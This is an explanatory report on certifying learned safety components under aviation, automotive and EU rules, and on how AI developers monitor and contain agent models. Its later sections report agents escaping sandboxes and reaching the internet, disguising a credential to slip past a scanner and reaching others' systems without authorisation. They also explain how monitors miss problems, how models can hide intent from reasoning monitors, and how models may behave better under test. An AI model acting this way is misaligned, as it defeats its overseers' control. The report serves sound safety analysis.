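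DO-178C doesn't require formal verification at any level, but its supplement DO-333 allows it at all of them. A proof can replace reviews and many tests, as Airbus's unit proofs did. The team must show that its method never reports a false property as true, and it must justify every assumption. Because a proof doesn't execute code, the team can't count executed statements and must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. The team must always run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer.

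ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, sets the level by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether they could avoid the harm. Its table is equivalent to scoring each factor and adding the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The factory vehicle can illustrate the method, though it isn't a road vehicle. A collision could kill (3), people cross its path all day (4), and most could step aside in time (2), so the total is 9 and the level is C. If workers had no room to step aside, the level would be D.

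According to Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at levels C and D. "Recommended" is the weaker of the standard's two positive grades. Tests against the requirements get the stronger one, "highly recommended", at every level. The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 has been replacing since 2023, and the general standard IEC 61508 use similar grades:

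| Standard | Levels, from least to most strict | Formal verification | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | E to A | Allowed at every level | Proof can replace many, but not all tests on the actual computer |
| ISO 26262 | A to D | Recommended at C and D | Highly recommended at every level |
| EN 50128 | 0 to 4 | Recommended at 1 and 2, highly recommended at 3 and 4 | Functional tests mandatory at 3 and 4 |
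| IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | Recommended at 2 and 3, highly recommended at 4 | Functional tests highly recommended at every level |

A proof therefore reduces work most clearly in aviation, where it can replace some of the planned testing. Manufacturers under the other three standards will probably still run most of their tests and use the proof as a stronger argument for a few properties.

### Published and draft rules for learned components

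The usual measures of test quality are of little use for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every neuron takes part in every calculation to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for switch-and-fallback designs, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. According to He and Schumann, it treats the output of a learned component as unassured even if all its inputs are assured. The monitor is conventional software, certified separately, so the aircraft always has a trustworthy signal about whether to use the component.

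The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the learned component too. In its guidance, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which means showing that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model copes with new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements in its proposed rules depend on both the AI's authority and its effect on safety. A system that advises a pilot would therefore need less evidence than one that acts alone.

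EASA's guidance is further along than its rules. The second issue of its concept paper appeared in March 2024. A third, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. The first proposal for the rules, from November 2025, sets general requirements. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

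The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Its first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without much risk. They agreed on a method that covers the network's design, training data and test results.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It covers only levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave 31 December 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later told an FAA meeting they were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples to follow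 in June 2027. Delseny and colleagues argue that standards for machine learning should grow gradually by consensus, as existing standards did, so some delay is unsurprising.

Regulators will still have to recognise the standard after it is published. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the finished model and is concerned that the standard emphasises how developers build it.

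Outside aviation, Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) lists two relevant documents from 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety in general, but as a technical report it offers only guidance. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a follow-up, TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 |
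|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft, comments closed in August |
| EASA's general AI rules | Proposed, responses to comments pending |
| EASA's rules for particular areas | Promised for 2026, not out by September |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, delayed by at least a year |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published |
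| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, no requirements |

### Lower levels for monitored components

A monitor would be more attractive if it let the manufacturer hold the detector to a lower integrity level. ISO 26262 allows this by letting engineers divide a safety requirement between two parts, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent and each can fulfil the requirement by itself. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or it can stay at level D for a monitor and its fallback while the main component needs only ordinary quality management.

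ARP4754, aviation's standard for developing whole systems, has a similar rule. If an accident requires two independent parts to fail together, one part can be at level A and the other as low as C, even when the accident would be catastrophic. In principle, a learned component at level C could therefore contribute to a highly critical function.

The regulators are more cautious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA grants no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, and that the FAA granted none for the altitude network. This doesn't clearly rule out an argument based on an independent monitor, but an applicant should get the regulator's agreement before designing a product around that argument.

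A monitor helps much less when its errors aren't independent of the detector's. Suppose each misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If a tenth of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as darkness, both fail about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

The monitor must also cover the hazard in question. If the vehicle's laser switch has a stopping margin large enough only for pallets, people's safety still depends on the detector, so its required safety level can't be lowered.

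Applicants can get another kind of credit from EASA for a monitor. Under the objectives that He and Schumann list from EASA's 2021 guidance, applicants assess whether their evidence on learning and explainability is sufficient. If it isn't, they have to add measures that reduce the remaining risk, and a monitor with a fallback is an obvious candidate. The monitor then compensates for the incomplete evidence without changing the component's level.

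Development tools are easier to get accepted. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This should make it easier to use AI assistants that write proofs, although the program that checks the proofs would need qualification instead.

### Uncertainty estimates as safety evidence

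Regulators already ask for statistics about a model as a whole. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence, including the expected error, a quantitative level of confidence, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA asks for numerical bounds on how well a model will perform on new data. A manufacturer that has measured its detector's error rate on independent images, with a confidence level, has evidence that fits both approaches.

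The uncertainty estimate that accompanies each output in operation is harder to use. If the vehicle is to slow down whenever the detector is uncertain, the safety case must show that the detector is uncertain in dangerous situations, including those rare in the calibration data. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, accept a model's confidence as useful evidence for handling unfamiliar inputs, but not as a substitute for an independent check, because it shares the model's blind spots. They work for a company whose product relies on such checks, but the studies of calibration under distribution shift support their point.

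The required failure rates are also hard to demonstrate with statistics alone. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* bound, demonstrating this would take three billion test hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. The robot safety grade that allows one dangerous failure in a million hours would require three million failure-free hours. A fleet of twenty vehicles, each running eight hours a day for 300 days a year, would need over 62 years to accumulate that many.

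An uncertainty estimate is therefore most useful to an assessor as one part of an argument. The manufacturer could use it to support a limited claim, for example that the detector rarely misses a person in good light, and rely on the switch or a lower speed in other light.

### Additions to an approved system

An assessor looks at everything that could affect the approved function, including monitors and estimates that engineers often describe as leaving the product unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, any change to the hardware or software on which a model runs requires an impact analysis. The analysis determines which parts of the evidence the applicant must renew, and the old approval doesn't carry over automatically. Computing an estimate on the same processor as the detector could delay the detector's stop commands, even if nobody uses the estimate.

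How much an addition reopens depends on the standard and the assessor, so the right-hand column of this table is a judgement:

| Addition to the vehicle | What changes | Likely work |
|---|---|---|
| Logger on a separate computer | A one-way copy of the signals | Show that it can't disturb the originals |
| Estimate on the vehicle's computer, for information only | Processor load | Repeat the timing tests |
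| Monitor that can apply the brakes | A new critical function | New hazard analysis and assessment |
| New alarm threshold within an approved range | One number | Check the value and how engineers chose it |
| Retrained detector | The learned component | Repeat its performance tests |

The fourth row depends on what the assessor has approved in advance. DO-178C lets a team verify certain data files separately from the program if it has already verified the program for every permitted value. A manufacturer could apply the same idea to a monitor by having the assessor approve a range of thresholds and a procedure for choosing among them, so that each recalibration would be routine maintenance.

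Methods that adjust themselves fit less well with what regulators accept. The FAA's first approvals are for models that don't change after deployment, and MAA (2025), Britain's military aviation regulator, likewise recommends that early machine-learning components stay fixed. Adaptive conformal prediction changes its error target after every decision, so even with a fixed detector, an assessor might regard the combination as a system that is still learning. Fixed limits on the adjustment would make the combination easier to defend.

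### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act could give companies another reason to install monitors. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and the systems must record events automatically. Organisations that use the systems must keep these logs for at least six months.

These duties have been delayed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. A system in service before the relevant date is affected only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner might therefore put off a redesign. Adding a separate logger seems unlikely to count as a significant change. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves most requirements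 to the laws of each sector.

The factory vehicle is a special case because it is machinery. According to the Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules in 2026, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the separate machinery law. The piece criticises this gap, giving the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The vehicle's manufacturer may have no AI-specific duty to keep such records yet, but it will need them to set thresholds, investigate near misses and support any later request for approval.

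## How AI developers monitor and contain models and agents

The factory vehicle's person detector has no specification, but it has only one task, so the manufacturer can at least count its errors. A general-purpose AI model may draft a contract and then reconfigure a server, so nobody can list everything it must and must not do. Developers also replace these models every few months, so evidence about them soon becomes outdated.

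A new version isn't always safer than the last. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking the user for permission. Safety tests of GPT-6 Astra couldn't have shown that its successor would be worse.

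Developers therefore rely heavily on monitors and on containment, which restricts what a model can reach. Neither needs a specification of the model itself.

### From single actions to whole sessions

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or sending messages. Many safety controls check each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this approach failed with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

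In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and published its results.

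In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. The purpose was clear only from the whole sequence and the model's written reasoning, which mentioned it openly.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the entire session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a security boundary, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. The company also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions.

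To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though some of the misses could have been serious under other circumstances. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' computing resources without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out. The replay is also an imperfect test because a model may behave differently the second time, even without new safeguards.

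### Monitoring in stages

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presented a larger monitoring system. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. These examine the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the workloads it monitors, although the figure varies widely between them.

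An example with invented numbers shows why the system has stages:

| Stage | Share of activity checked | Computing per check, relative to the activity | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Reviewer model | 5% | 200% | 10% |
| Investigator | 0.5% | 1,600% | 8% |

The total is 20%, whereas a reviewer model that read everything would add 200% by itself. However, later stages never receive what the first stage misses. If each of the three stages detects 90% of the real problems it receives, only 73% of all real problems reach a person. Developers can make the first stage more sensitive, but it then passes on more false alarms, which raises the total above 20%.

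Classifiers can screen users' requests and a model's answers in public products, where a false alarm means refusing a harmless request. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would refuse 10,000 of them. A company without access to the model's internal activity has to monitor inputs, outputs and tool use instead.

If OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The factory vehicle should also stop by default when an alarm is unexplained.

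Unlike the vehicle's braking monitor, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Training can teach a model to leave it out if an automated grader penalises suspicious reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has still found monitoring harder as models become more capable.

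### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls of their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), they used shared infrastructure to do so. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and some runs in which models used tools had no monitoring.

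OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, and a replay can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

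An unplanned incident on 20 September was a more realistic test. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to gain limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model ran for another two and a half hours. That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule allows for its most serious alerts.

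The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central stop control called Control Room, which ends a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a job's own shutdown fails. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 1,800 in two and a half hours.

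Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed three incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes two causes of the incidents at both companies. Some models exploited vulnerabilities in their isolation. Others used routes that configuration errors had left open, while their instructions described the environment as a simulation. The article's author works for a security company, which has an interest in stressing technical boundaries, but the distinction between the two causes matters for deciding where a proof could help.

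### What verified isolation could have prevented

The right-hand column of this table is an inference from what seL4's proofs cover. Neither company has reported a test of it.

| Failure | Could verified isolation have helped? |
|---|---|
| A model exploits a flaw in the sandbox software | Yes, if the flaw was in the part covered by the proof |
| Agents reach other systems through a shared service | Only if the access policy forbade that route |
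| Engineers configure a network service wrongly | No, unless they also check the configuration |
| An alert doesn't stop the run | No, but the stop control could have its own proof |
| Nobody monitors a run | No |
| An agent misuses access it needs for its work | No |

A verified kernel enforces whatever access policy engineers give it, even a wrong one, so they would also have to check the configuration to catch the September error. They could represent each computer and service as a point and each permitted connection as an arrow, then have a program check that no chain of arrows leads from a training job to the internet. This covers every route in the diagram, but the diagram would omit a service that forwards data without anyone knowing.

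The stop control looks like a better first candidate for proof, because it does one thing and engineers can state its task in the same notation as the vehicle's braking rule:

□ (stop → ◇≤35s □ no output)

The second square requires the output to stay off, much as the vehicle must stay stopped after braking. A complete rule would also specify who may restart the job.

OpenAI now runs its most advanced training and most evaluations without live internet access, and gives models a stored collection of web content to search. Diario TI points out that the system still has some outside connections because staff need them to operate and monitor the experiments. Several layers of isolation are meant to prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet.

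OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of this infrastructure, with access to its code and configuration. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. They also discovered a vulnerability in Brotli, compression software that widely used web tools rely on. Outside evaluators caution that they haven't verified all the fixes.

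Proof could probably have prevented some of these problems but not all. A verified kernel might have ruled out the escapes if they came from faults in the software that separates the virtual machines. It wouldn't have corrected Brotli, and seL4's current proofs don't rule out leaks through timing. A research cluster is also far larger than a helicopter's mission computer, so developers could start by verifying a gateway that all outside traffic has to pass through, which is the kind of component ARIA wants teams to verify.

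OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Once employees use the model for work, they may give it access to the internet, internal messages and code. Sandboxing then protects less, because the agent needs some of that access to do its job.

### Permission rules for agent tools

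Permission rules limit what an agent can do with its access. The proofs about Amazon's Cedar language show that engineers can verify the logic that applies such rules. But a permitted action can still be dangerous, as He and Yu (2026) point out in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. In their example, an agent investigating database connection timeouts wrongly blames the firewall and opens the database to the whole internet. The rules allow the command because it is correctly written and the agent has permission to change firewall settings.

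He and Yu argue that fixed rules can't judge whether a permitted action is safe in context. That is true in general, but a rule could have prevented this mistake. If the operator requires that the database never accept connections from the public internet, a program can check every proposed change against that requirement. But somebody has to think of the danger first. In a second example, an agent frees disk space by deleting a folder of backups marked "active" because it misunderstands the word, a mistake few operators would have written a rule to prevent.

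For such cases, He and Yu propose a panel of AI models. The agent submits the change it wants to make, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the evidence behind the request. Models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, vote on the request. A separate gate carries out the change only if the votes meet a threshold, which is stricter for riskier changes. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds.

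On 500 scenarios about cloud systems, the panel reduced the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3%. A rough calculation shows what such a result depends on. Suppose each model wrongly approves 18.5% of unsafe changes and a change needs unanimous approval:

| Models on the panel | Independent errors | All errors occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 18.5% |
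| 4 | 0.1% | 18.5% |

The published result is close to what three or four models with independent errors would achieve. Real models may do worse. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even across providers for the larger, more accurate models. He and Yu require a mix of model families for this reason. But they tested their own platform on scenarios inspired by real infrastructure, and left ambiguous cases out of the safety results. An agent allowed to resubmit rejected changes would also get more unsafe ones approved, as with the vehicle's route planner and its repeated proposals. An independent test on real changes would be much better evidence.

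The gate is the part of this design that suits formal proof. It only has to check signatures, count votes and refuse everything else.

### Checking answers against a formal policy

Some products apply formal logic to a model's answers. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, compare an answer with a policy expressed as logical rules. Suppose a technician's assistant has to follow the rule that a vehicle may return to service after a late stop only if someone has tested its brakes:

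(late stop ∧ return to service) → brakes tested

The assistant tells the technician that the vehicle can go back to work without a test because the floor was wet. The check would work roughly as follows:

1. A language model translates the answer into the same terms as the rule: late stop ∧ return to service ∧ ¬brakes tested.
2. A solver looks for any situation in which both the rule and the answer are true.
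3. There is none, so the product reports a contradiction.

The solver checks formulas exactly, but the translation into formulas can introduce errors. If one answer in 20 is mistranslated, the solver uses the wrong formula for that answer. The policy may have been mistranslated too, for instance if the written version also requires a test after every collision and the formal version omits this. The solver also can't verify that the technician tested the brakes.

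Exact checks can also leave some decisions to people, as in Tan's trial on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 fixed checks at the first attempt, so the workflow accepted it. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but engineers had to judge them because there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough. One successful run doesn't show how often the method would fail, and Tan doesn't claim that the whole workflow is dependable.

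A company that wants to buy such a product should treat the vendor's accuracy figures as claims about the vendor's own test questions. Experts can review a sample of the company's own questions and answers, including ones the product approved.

### Safety cases for AI training

Several AI researchers want developers to support their decisions with safety cases, as the makers of industrial systems do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan say the debate about how to do this is still at an early stage.

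OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, discusses safety cases for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. It argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any such run with a frontier model. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unplanned behaviour.

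The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express lists some of the recommended measures:

- Developers review training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them.
- Versions of the model from the current training run attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach.
- Records of agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
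- A live monitor with few misses alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run.

The September incident had already shown that the automatic pause needs its own tests. The monitor raised its alarm, but a safety case that relied on the pause would have been wrong. A developer could test the pause by triggering harmless alarms during real runs, much as a factory tests its emergency stops.

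Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to interpret. The vehicle's detector gives the same output for the same image in a test and in the factory, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, a thousand successful tests may reveal little about how it will behave in use, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting limits beyond which training can't continue.

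The guidelines don't cover the use of models after training. But by November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The vehicle manufacturer's safety case, by contrast, goes to an external assessor. The commentator thezvi thinks full use of the guidelines would be a great improvement but doubts it would be enough.

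OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceed set levels of capability. InfoCom reports that the requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity (how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) and other evaluations. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
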